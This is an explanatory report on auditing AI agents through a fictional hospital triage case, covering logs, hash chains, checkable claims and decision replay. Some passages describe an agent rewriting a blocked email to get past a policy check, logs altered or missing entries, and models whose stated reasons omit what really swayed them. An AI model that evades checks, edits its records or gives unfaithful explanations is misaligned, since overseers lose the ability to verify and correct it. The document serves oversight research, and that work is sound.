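*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five dimensions that an auditor needs for a sound verdict on an agent's action. The last column applies them to the night when patient B got the bed.

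| Dimension | Auditor's question | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The assistant gave the last bed to patient B |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It had just switched to crisis care |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the policy? | Whether the hospital's conditions for crisis care were met |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The bed feed, the assistant, and any doctor who confirmed the result |
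| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Whether anyone could have edited the log |

The record needs context because an action can look normal in isolation. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting round the check. If a doctor had refused a switch to crisis care at 02:05 and the assistant had switched anyway at 02:14, a log that listed only switches would omit the refusal.

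A policy check can have three results: the action complied, it broke the policy, or the record is not enough to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that the check is always undecidable if the policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains. Suppose the hospital lets the assistant switch only when its estimated probability of a crisis is above a threshold. If the log omits that estimate, nobody can tell from it whether the assistant followed the rule, however many entries with patients' scores it contains.

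They concede that this is not a deep result, but in practice it means someone has to choose the record's fields before anyone knows what a future dispute will be about.

### From an assurance to a checkable claim

A hospital might tell patients that it uses crisis care only in a crisis. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that nobody can check such a statement until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

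Their main example is a fictional firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The checkable version of this claim covers every email with an attachment that the firm's agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the file before the email was sent, under version 3 of the policy. The records come from the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the gateway that delivers the mail.

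The same method could turn the hospital's assurance into this claim:

| Element | Triage claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Triage rules 3.1: use crisis care only if the estimated probability of a crisis is above the threshold |
| Actions and period | Every intensive-care bed that the assistant allocated in February |
| Records and writers | The assistant's log, written by the supplier's software; the bed-management log, written by the hospital's own system |
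| Rule for the verdict | One proven violation contradicts the claim; support requires a compliant entry for every allocation in the bed-management log; otherwise the claim is undecidable |

Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. In the fictional firm's case, one email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server, which is enough to contradict the firm's claim. Zhao and colleagues treat another email as undecidable because the server has lost its log for the relevant hour and an approval may have existed. The case is invented for teaching, so it shows how the method works but not how well auditors would do with it.

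The wording of a claim also determines what it can prove. The claim in the table is about the assistant's estimate, so the hospital could support it and still have used crisis care on a quiet night. To show that the crisis was real, the hospital would need a claim that cites another record, such as the ward's own count of patients.

### Recording the alternatives

A record can also include the options a system rejected. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes storing a "decision artifact" whenever software chooses how to carry out a request. The artifact would contain the request, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the chosen plan, the rejected options with reasons, and the ranking behind the choice.

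Chernov built a prototype and compared its records with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a computer system at a time. The comparison used six questions:

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
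| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can a reviewer reproduce the decision from the record? | Yes | No |

"Yes" means that the record had enough information to answer the question. The artifact had enough for six questions and the log for two. Chernov also reproduced all 10 tested decisions from their artifacts alone.

These results are weaker than they look. Chernov designed the system, wrote the questions and ran the test. An admission controller never receives the alternatives, so its log could not have contained the answers to questions about them. A decision counted as reproduced if the system had chosen the highest-ranked option that passed the policy check, so a record could pass that test even if the ranking was wrong.

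The prototype also stores nothing about the circumstances at the time, although the proposal calls for recording them. A triage record of this kind could answer all six questions, show that patient B ranked above patient A under the crisis weights, and let a reviewer reproduce the ranking, but it would not explain why the crisis weights applied.

### How a hash-linked log works

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, a tiny change to the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. A hash-linked log, or hash chain, uses these codes to expose changes:

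1. The system writes an entry that includes the hash of the entry before it.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole new entry.
3. It includes that hash in the next entry, and so on.
4. To check the log, a reviewer recalculates each hash and compares it with the one stored in the next entry.

Here are three entries from the triage assistant, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
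|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 02:13, ordinary care, crisis estimate 0.61 | c07e | 5a91 |
| 42 | 02:14, crisis care, crisis estimate 0.72 | 5a91 | e3b8 |
| 43 | 02:15, crisis care, crisis estimate 0.73 | e3b8 | 19fd |

If someone later changed the estimate in entry 42 to 0.92 to make the switch look more justified, the entry's hash would no longer match the hash stored in entry 43, e3b8. Deleting entry 42 or swapping it with another entry would also cause a mismatch.

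A person who controls the storage could recalculate entry 43 and every entry after it. *AuditWeave* (2026), which proposes such a log for data processing, acknowledges that its chain cannot reveal this without an outside copy of the latest hash. If a regulator had received 19fd at 02:15, the rewritten log would no longer match it. The outside copy would also help detect whether someone had cut off the end of the log. According to *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, a shortened chain still passes its own check.

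*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes such hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. It publishes one hash per batch of events, which cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. In the paper's tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. A hospital and its supplier could use a cheaper method if both trusted the same outside body to hold the hashes.

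### Events that never reached the log

If the assistant never writes entry 42, it will link entry 43 to entry 41 and the chain will still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in the software that runs a coding agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain, then made the software omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

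Logs can also be incomplete without interference. The researchers ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, exactly as released, and its logs lacked some of the model's attempted actions in 19 of 28 runs. The software had rejected replies that broke its rules and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful readers don't reliably notice such problems. In a test with 115 altered logs, the best language model flagged 49% of them, along with 5% of the unaltered originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. A second ledger, kept outside the agent's software, exposed 64 of 66 alterations in another set of logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The researchers set the rules for this comparison before the logs existed, which makes the result more convincing.

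A hospital may already have a second record to check the assistant's log against, because its bed-management system lists every patient who enters intensive care. If that list shows five allocations and the log shows four, the log may be missing one, or a doctor may have placed a patient without using the assistant. A reviewer could identify the unmatched patient from the two records, but would still have to investigate why the log has no entry.

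Sequence numbers can also reveal missing records. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that separate components number each event as it passes between an agent and its tools, so that a missing event leaves a gap. This would not work if the triage assistant assigned its own numbers, because it could leave out an event without skipping a number. *HANSARD* also proposes that, before the system starts work, the operator publish a signed list of what it will record. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that has disappeared from evidence the operator never planned to keep.

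A crash can also lose an entry if the system acts before writing it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tested a prototype that can wait for storage to confirm an entry before it returns a decision and a signed receipt. Waiting raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That could be too slow for a service with thousands of requests a second, but a person allocating a hospital bed would not notice it.

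Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that partial evidence can still narrow down how a system behaved. If entry 42 were missing from the log, entries 41 and 43 would still show that the assistant had switched to crisis care between 02:13 and 02:15, but not why.

None of these methods tests whether the bed feed was right. If the feed freezes, two systems that read it will still agree, and both logs will be complete and unaltered.

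### When the assistant should switch

The record also needs a threshold that a reviewer can check. Suppose the assistant estimates the probability p that the hospital is in a real crisis. If it switches to crisis care when there is no crisis, the cost is W. If it stays in ordinary care during a crisis, the cost is S. The expected costs are:

- Switch: (1 − p) × W
- Stay: p × S

Switching is better when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × W, where p is the probability that switching is correct, S is the loss from wrongly not switching, and W is the loss from wrongly switching. The threshold for p is therefore W / (W + S). ChatGPT's age prediction and Meta's removal thresholds involved the same calculation, with one of the losses set to 1.

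In this example, the hospital considers wrongly switching twice as bad as wrongly staying, so W is 2 and S is 1. The threshold is 2 / 3, or about 0.67. At 02:14, the bed feed shows 118% occupancy, meaning 118 patients for every 100 staffed beds, and the assistant estimates a crisis probability of 0.72. The assistant switches because the expected loss is 0.28 × 2 = 0.56 for switching and 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 for staying.

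The result depends on the weights given to the two possible errors, and those weights are value judgements. If the hospital considered a wrong switch three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold would be 0.75 and the assistant would stay in ordinary care, where patient A has the higher score. The record should therefore include the weights as well as the threshold, so that a reviewer can ask who chose them and why.

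As with the moderation scores, the formula assumes that the estimates are accurate as probabilities. A reader can't check this from one entry but might be able to from a few hundred.

### A full entry for the triage case

The entry below combines fields from several sources and uses fictional values. No paper proposes the whole entry. Several fields come from research on agents. *HANSARD* suggests numbering events, and *Brain API* suggests recording the rejected alternative. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes the policy version and a reference to the previous record in its minimum entry. The previous regime, the threshold and the expiry come from the cases in hospitals, chat assistants and content moderation, where decisions were harder to judge without them.

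| Field | Stored value | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and previous hash | 42; 5a91 | Look for missing or altered entries |
| Time | 9 February 2027, 02:14:07 | Match the entry with other hospital records |
| Active regime | Crisis care | Identify the priorities that applied |
| Previous regime | Ordinary care | Confirm that the priorities changed |
| Rule version | Triage rules 3.1; crisis estimator 1.4 | Find the exact weights and program |
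| Triggering evidence | Bed occupancy 118%, received from the bed feed at 02:13 | Compare the figure with an outside source |
| Estimate | 0.72 probability of a crisis | Check how the assistant interpreted the evidence |
| Threshold | 0.67, from error costs of 2 and 1 | Recalculate it or question the costs |
| Rejected alternative | Stay in ordinary care: expected cost 0.72, against 0.56 for switching | See how close the decision was |
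| Authority | Automatic switch under rules that the medical director approved on 4 January; no confirmation by a doctor | Find out who was responsible |
| Expiry | 04:14, unless a new entry renews crisis care | Check whether crisis care lasted too long |
| Display | Text shown on the intensive-care doctor's screen from 02:14:08 | Establish what the doctor could have known |

The bed would have a separate entry, with both patients' ratings and scores and a reference to entry 42. While the assistant stays in ordinary care, it should record the same fields at regular intervals, with crisis care as the rejected alternative. The supplier could also store when the occupancy figure last changed, which would help a reviewer spot a feed that has stopped updating.

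If a doctor had to confirm the switch, the authority field would need more detail. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running many agents together, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right and records the person's identity and authority, the information they saw, their decision, the time, and any changes they made. The information they saw matters because a doctor who confirmed crisis care after seeing the 118% figure made a different decision from one who saw only a button marked "Continue".

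A reviewer can repeat the last step of this decision by dividing 2 by 3 and comparing the result with 0.72. To reproduce the 0.72, they would need version 1.4 of the estimator and everything it took as input. If occupancy were only one of several inputs, the evidence field would have to include the others.

A language model would be harder to replay, because it can give different answers to the same input. Sardianos and colleagues would store the model version, the settings and seed that control its random choices, and every response from its tools. If the replay still doesn't match exactly, they propose running the case many times and reporting the range of results.

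### A matching display

The doctor doesn't need all twelve fields at two in the morning. A display based on entry 42 could read:

"CRISIS CARE since 02:14. Survival benefit first. Beds 118% full. Ends 04:14 unless renewed."

This wording is a proposal, and hospitals would have to test it with doctors. It includes the regime's name, its main priority, the evidence for it and when it expires. The occupancy figure is probably the most useful part, because a doctor who can see empty beds has reason to doubt the figure. Tapping the line could open the full entry.

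In ordinary care, the same place on the screen could read "ORDINARY CARE. Most urgent first", followed by the current occupancy. A doctor in the middle of a real disaster could see from this that the assistant had not switched regimes. But pilots often missed mode labels that were always in view, so a hospital should not rely on this label alone.

### The costs of detail

A record like this one needs little storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event. At one entry a minute, the added bytes would total about 269 megabytes a year. Storing every admission note that a language model read would take much more space. The assistant could store only a hash of each note, but a reviewer would then depend on the hospital to keep the originals.

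Patient privacy is a more serious constraint. Entry 42 contains no information about any patient, so the hospital could show it to patient A's family without revealing anything about patient B. The separate entry for the bed contains both patients' details. This is a good reason to record the choice of regime and the choice of patient in different entries.

Beshane warns that hashing fails to protect data with few possible values. For example, if urgency ratings run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, only 11 ratings are possible. Someone who finds the hash of a single rating can calculate all 11 hashes and see which one matches.

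Encryption protects such data better. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so a hospital could let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without exposing the others. The protection is weaker if a court orders the hospital to hand over a batch key, which opens every entry in the batch. Sardianos and colleagues also set separate retention periods for an entry's contents and its hash. The hospital could delete patients' details when the law requires it and still prove that an entry had existed, but a reviewer could no longer judge the decision.

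Leaving out the raw data avoids some of these risks but removes evidence. *PerceptFence* records its decisions about a shared screen without storing the text on it. This protects the person sharing the screen, but a reviewer cannot check later whether the software misread the text. A triage supplier that stored "occupancy high" instead of 118% would create the same problem with much less justification, because the figure doesn't identify anyone.

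Detail can also make the relevant entry harder to find. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only about 1 in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant, while a search of structured fields returned only relevant results. They used synthetic data, so a hospital might see a smaller difference. Even so, the result is a reason to record the regime, the estimate and the threshold in separate fields instead of in one sentence.

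Alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they see too many, depends on how much the assistant displays rather than how much it stores. The assistant can record an entry every minute without interrupting anyone. A sound or flashing border makes sense when the regime changes, but not each time the assistant confirms that the regime has not changed.

Even alerts for real changes could become a nuisance if the estimate hovered around the threshold. With estimates of 0.66, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.69 in successive minutes, the assistant would change regime three times. The hospital could prevent this by requiring the estimate to fall below 0.55 before the assistant returns to ordinary care, though the assistant would sometimes stay in crisis care too long. Each entry would then have to include both thresholds.

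## Whether the recorded regime is the one the system acted on

Entry 42 lists crisis care as the active regime. If the triage assistant uses a formula, and the program takes the regime's name and weights from the same setting, the recorded regime will always match the one in effect. A reviewer can confirm this by recalculating a score.

With a language model, the recorded regime may not be the one the model acted on. For example, the software might send the model two patients' notes with the instruction "Ordinary care: put the most urgent patient first" and log "ordinary care". The log shows which instruction the model received, but somebody has to study the model's choices to find out whether it followed that instruction.

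### Following an instruction about priorities

Experiments disagree about how well such instructions work. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) measured how strongly models' responses expressed each of ten values. Instructing a model to favour one value made that value rank first in all 20 combinations of model and value, including for values such as power and hedonism that the models had initially ranked low.

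A regime may have to set a whole order of priorities, which seems to be harder. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare 16 values in the abstract. They then put each model's own ranking into its system prompt and had it choose between actions in a set of 3,000 dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many moved further away, and the Claude models' choices consistently moved further away. Mahajan and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues, in which system prompts improved alignment by about 23% with a set of three values but by only about 4% with six.

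The triage assistant has only two values, so it is closer to the easy cases. But its regimes also specify how much weight each value gets. A model could put urgency first in both regimes, or give it a weight of 0.6 when the hospital had approved 0.8. Neither experiment tested for such errors.

### Inferring priorities from choices

VALUEPRISM is a method for estimating a decision-maker's priorities from the choices they make. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, applied it to 12 language models and 25 US physicians. It uses four values from medical ethics:

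- autonomy: letting patients decide about their own care
- beneficence: doing what is best for the patient
- nonmaleficence: not causing harm that a doctor could have predicted
- justice: weighing one person's interests fairly against everyone else's

The benchmark has 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of them and rejected 60, and two physicians reviewed each remaining case. Each physician on the panel answered every case once, and each model answered every case ten times.

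Each option has a tag for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. In one case, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. For each value, the method subtracts the second option's tag from the first's to get a difference, Δ. It then fits four weights, w, to this equation, where p is the proportion of answers that choose the first option:

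log(p / (1 − p)) = w(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × Δ(beneficence) + w(nonmaleficence) × Δ(nonmaleficence) + w(justice) × Δ(justice)

Suppose discharge has the opposite tags, so the differences are +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice. For a model with weights of 0.5 for beneficence, 0.3 for nonmaleficence, 0.2 for autonomy and 0.1 for justice, the weighted differences would add up to 1, and the model would choose the hold about 73% of the time. The regression starts from the choices across all 50 cases and finds the weights that best explain them. A further step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

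| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the 12 models were no further from the pooled physicians than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy much less weight. Models also repeated their own answers far more consistently than physicians agreed with one another. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, whereas in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of physicians chose the same option.

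Forcing a choice can make a model's priorities look more definite than they are. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference", many did so in most cases, leaving too few decisive answers for a reliable ranking. To check for a similar effect, Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose. About 99% of responses still recommended one option, though the prompt presented only two.

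The weights also depend on the tags, and physicians often disagreed about those. Eight physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, and pairs agreed on 59% of tags on average. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all. With the new tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept the same order of all four values. The models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed much less. VALUEPRISM is therefore better for comparing decision-makers than for establishing that a particular model puts justice above autonomy.

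### Running the same cases under each regime

Chandak and colleagues leave for future work the experiment that would test a regime label, which is to give the same model different instructions about values and run the same cases again. A hospital could adapt it to the triage assistant:

1. Clinicians write notes for pairs of patients in which one is more urgent and the other would benefit more, and agree on each patient's ratings.
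2. The model chooses between the patients in every pair several times under the ordinary care instruction, then under the crisis care instruction.
3. A regression estimates the weight on urgency separately for each instruction.
4. The hospital compares these weights with the ones it approved.

The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Instruction and log entry | Approved weight on urgency | Weight inferred from choices | Patient favoured by the inferred weight |
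|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 0.8 | 0.75 | A |
| Crisis care | 0.2 | 0.55 | A |

The crisis instruction shifted the model's weighting in the right direction, but not enough to change the decision. With a weight of 0.55 on urgency, patient A scores 0.675 and patient B 0.635, so A would still get the bed even though the log recorded "crisis care". A reviewer who saw only that label would have no reason to suspect the mismatch.

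The hospital would have to run this test separately from its normal work, because a night's real decisions would be too few. With one answer to each of the 50 cases, Chandak and colleagues could distinguish only 11 of the 25 physicians' priorities from equal weighting. The hospital would also have to repeat the test when the supplier updated the model. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the same cases on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.2. Its weight on autonomy was about twice that of GPT-5.2, its weight on justice was less than half, and its majority recommendation differed in 6 of the 50 cases.

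Such a test shows how a model tends to behave, which may differ from what it did at 02:14. For a disputed decision, a reviewer could run the two patients' actual notes under both instructions. If patient B gets the bed nearly every time under crisis care and patient A does under ordinary care, the instruction probably decided the result. If B gets the bed under both, the family may be right that the system used the wrong regime, but that would not explain why A lost the bed.

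### When behaviour shifts but the label stays the same

The test cases also need to vary in ways that should make no difference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used this approach in ContextAdapt, which covers honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. They took the rules from 24 professional and regulatory documents and tested 12 models, sampling ten responses to each scenario. Three of the models also judged whether each response recommended the right action and what justification it gave, without being told which model had written it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used the majority or median of the three verdicts.

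In the main set of 107 scenarios, the models recommended the appropriate action 95.9% of the time. A second set of 144 scenarios varied the stakes but kept the professional obligation the same. For example, a doctor would have a duty to be candid with a patient whether the consequences were serious or minor. Models acted appropriately in 93.7% of responses when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low.

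Some differences were much larger than the 10.3-point average. On honesty in medicine, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 100% at high stakes to 8.8% at low stakes. On medical confidentiality, most models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes. Both results fit a tendency to disclose more when the situation seems more serious. A log that recorded only "medical confidentiality rules apply" would have the same entry for responses that kept the secret and responses that revealed it.

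No medical or legal professional checked the benchmark, so "appropriate" means that a response agreed with the researchers' reading of the documents. The average effect of stakes is fairly consistent across judges, ranging from 9.2 to 11.3 points.

Emotional details and personal relationships can shift a model's choices too. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the descriptions by stating the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning strangers into people close to the decision-maker. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that were initially strict about rules shifted about as much as the others, so a good result on plain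 cases does not show that a model will resist such details.

Not every shift is a mistake. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people and found that they also changed their answers, most strongly when the dilemma involved someone close to them. But a hospital would not want the assistant to favour a patient because her admission note mentions her terrified children. It could test for this by adding that detail to a note, keeping both patients' ratings the same, and checking whether the assistant gives the bed to a different patient.

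Sauter and Schirmer could also strengthen or weaken these shifts in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by adjusting its internal activity. Software could log the strength of the adjustment as a number, which would be more precise than logging a prompt, but the hospital would still have to measure how a given strength changed the model's choices. The adjustment also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

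### Reasons written by the model

A supplier might add a "reason" field in which the model generates an explanation of its choice. For the last bed, the field could read "Patient B has the greater survival benefit." That is true, because B's rating is 0.8 and A's is 0.4, but it would omit the real reason if the model favoured B because one note mentioned a motorway pile-up.

Models often leave out such influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading patterns to the examples in a prompt, such as always putting the correct answer in the same position. The patterns swayed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations. Reasoning models do better than other models, but they still acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*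 (2026).

Explanations can also sound more balanced than the decisions they accompany. In the VALUEPRISM study, models' written answers mentioned most of the values on both sides of each dilemma, but the models then made nearly the same choice every time. A mention of autonomy in a reason field doesn't show that autonomy had much influence on the decision. In ContextAdapt, nearly all the recommended actions were appropriate, but the share of responses that cited the correct professional framework ranged from 25.6% to 76.9% across models. That experiment did not test whether the models acted for the reasons they gave.

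*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines three properties that could be used to test a reason field. The last column applies them to patient B's bed.

| Property | Definition | Test for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer | Can someone predict the choice from the reason alone? |
| Completeness | The reasoning captures everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer | Does removing the pile-up from the note change the choice, although the reason never mentions it? |
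| Necessity | Changing the reasoning changes the answer | If the reason said that A had the greater benefit, would the model choose A? |

A reason the model writes after choosing cannot pass the necessity test, because it comes too late to affect the choice. The supplier could make the model write the reason first, but the model might still base its choice on the notes alone.

Asking for numbers instead of sentences makes errors easier to measure. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choose on behalf of characters, for example which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. It estimated the weights behind the choices and compared them with the weights the models reported. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40, respectively. After the models were trained to report their weights, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for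 only about half of the variation.

A model can learn to follow a set of priorities before it can report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as one who cared about the noise and price of washing machines. Early in training, the weights the model gave to such attributes when choosing already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those it used. Later, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights.

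The delay matters for a hospital that trains a model on its own triage rules. The model might follow the crisis weights well but log the wrong ones, which would lead a reviewer to wrongly suspect its decisions. In some smaller models, the reported weights were negatively correlated with the weights used, so the reports were misleading.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise accurate reports without relying on the reports themselves. They compared the parts of a model that contributed to its choices with the parts that contributed to its reports. Across 32 matched pairs, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. This is an early result from artificial preferences, and the test needs access to the model's internals. The supplier might have that access, but a hospital using the model over the internet probably would not.

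The surrounding software should therefore record the instruction, the patients' notes and the choice. It can also store the model's explanation, in a field labeled as the model's own account.

### Priorities that change by degrees

A label may also be too simple to describe priorities that change gradually. *Accounting for Context* argues that the weight given to an ethical theory should depend on how reliable that theory is in the circumstances. It gives the example of a firefighting robot in a hospital, in a country under blockade, that has time to save only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that could save many people if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

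The robot starts with a weight of 0.6 on utilitarianism, which favours the best overall consequences, and 0.4 on a rule to help anyone in immediate danger. Its forecast about the blockade is unreliable because it has little time or computing power, so for the left room it multiplies the utilitarian weight by 0.1, which gives 0.06, and leaves the rule's weight at 0.4. Dividing both by their total of 0.46 gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule. The outcome in the right room, a saved life, doesn't depend on a forecast, so the weights there stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

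Labelling this robot "utilitarian" or "rule-based" would be misleading, and even a single pair of weights would be incomplete, because the robot uses different weights for each room. In another version of the example, two theories both rate the left room higher, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3, but the robot goes right. With separate weights for each room, the totals are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right. *Accounting for Context* defends this result, but a reviewer who saw only the ratings would probably conclude that the robot had malfunctioned. The reviewer would need both sets of weights in the log to understand the choice.

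The triage assistant could also change its weight on urgency gradually, for example by setting it to 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the estimated probability of a crisis. The weight would be 0.8 when a crisis was impossible and 0.2 when it was certain. At 02:14, with p at 0.72, it would be about 0.37. A rise in p from 0.66 to 0.68 would lower the weight only from 0.404 to 0.392, whereas with the existing threshold the same rise lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2. Small errors in the estimate would therefore matter less.

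The gradual rule still involves a value judgement. It gives patient B the bed whenever p is above 0.5, although the hospital's own judgement of how bad each error is puts the threshold at 0.67. The hospital could choose a different curve, but a medical director may find it harder to approve a curve than two fixed sets of weights. Some rules have real thresholds, and a label suits them well. Idaho's crisis standards were either active or inactive in a given district, and some exceptions to medical confidentiality apply only when the potential harm is serious enough.

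One reply is to log the weights instead of a label. An entry reading "urgency 0.37, survival benefit 0.63, crisis estimate 0.72" describes the blend exactly, and the profiles in DARPA's triage programme already express priorities similarly. This works for a formula because the logged weights are the ones that determine the score.

With a language model, the number could be the weight in the instruction, the weight the model reports, or the weight that tests infer from its choices. In the invented test above, the instruction gave urgency a weight of 0.2 and the model's choices implied 0.55. The log should store these as separate fields, with the date of the test. Instructed weights may also not be comparable across values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompts models to express values at four intensities from −2 to +2, but defines each intensity relative to that value's range, so a +2 for one value is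 not necessarily as strong as a +2 for another.

The hospital could keep the labels for doctors and define each one as a range of weights. If "crisis care" meant a weight on urgency between 0.1 and 0.4, the label would cover the gradual rule's 0.37. The language model's 0.55 would fall outside the range, so the hospital would know the label was wrong.

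## Using the record to challenge a decision

A record that matches the system's behaviour can let people review the decision, but it doesn't give patient A anyone to complain to, so the patient may still be unable to contest it.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its account of reviewability on English administrative law, under which courts examine decisions by public bodies. Judges generally ask whether the process was proper rather than whether they agree with the result. Decision-makers must consider all the relevant information, ignore anything irrelevant, and avoid relying on incorrect facts. A court can check much of this without understanding the model, by looking at which data its designers selected and which data it received for the decision.

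Their framework covers the whole life of a system, from the decision to buy it to later audits. At each stage, the organisation should keep records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The records should show what happened in practice, which often differs from written procedure. For the triage assistant, they would include minutes of the meeting at which the hospital decided that a wrong switch was twice as bad as a missed crisis. Yurrita (2023) similarly argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people need the reasons for developing and deploying a system, as well as the reasons for its output, to contest a decision.

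A decision can be reviewable without patients having to read all this. Cobbe and colleagues object to making people responsible for understanding the models used to judge them, and intend the records mainly for those who build, run and oversee such systems. They also warn that transparency "will only go so far without substantive accountability and control mechanisms".

People can sometimes contest a decision without seeing the system's log. An adult whom ChatGPT has placed under its rules for minors, for example, can prove their age with a passport. But Patient A's medical chart doesn't show how many beds were occupied, so her challenge depends on the hospital's other records.

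### Replaying the decision

In the fictional case, entry 42 records a switch to crisis care at 02:14 on 9 February 2027, based on a bed occupancy of 118%. Suppose that figure was wrong. The hospital had 100 staffed beds and 94 patients in them. A ward with 24 patients had changed its name in the bed system that evening, and the feed counted them under both names. Patient A's family asks for a review, which has six steps:

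1. **Find the regime and its trigger.** Entry 42 gives crisis care, 118% occupancy and a crisis probability of 0.72.
2. **Check the trigger against another source.** The hospital's admissions list for 02:13 has 94 patients in staffed beds.
3. **Test the replay.** Given the recorded inputs, version 1.4 of the estimator returns 0.72 again, so the reviewer can trust the replay.
4. **Correct the input.** With 94% in place of 118% and everything else unchanged, the estimator returns 0.31.
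5. **Apply the threshold.** Since 0.31 is below 0.67, the assistant should have stayed in ordinary care.
6. **Score the patients again.** In ordinary care, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.56, so A should have got the bed.

The hospital had judged a wrong switch to be twice as bad as a missed crisis, so it could not easily use that judgement to defend the switch. At a 0.31 probability of a crisis, switching has an expected loss of 0.69 × 2 = 1.38, and staying has an expected loss of 0.31. Switching would be right only if a missed crisis were more than about 2.2 times as bad as a wrong switch.

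Most of the record's fields are necessary for at least one step:

| Missing item | What the reviewer could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Active regime | See directly that the crisis weights applied |
| Time | Find the matching line in the admissions list |
| Triggering evidence | Discover that the assistant had the wrong occupancy figure |
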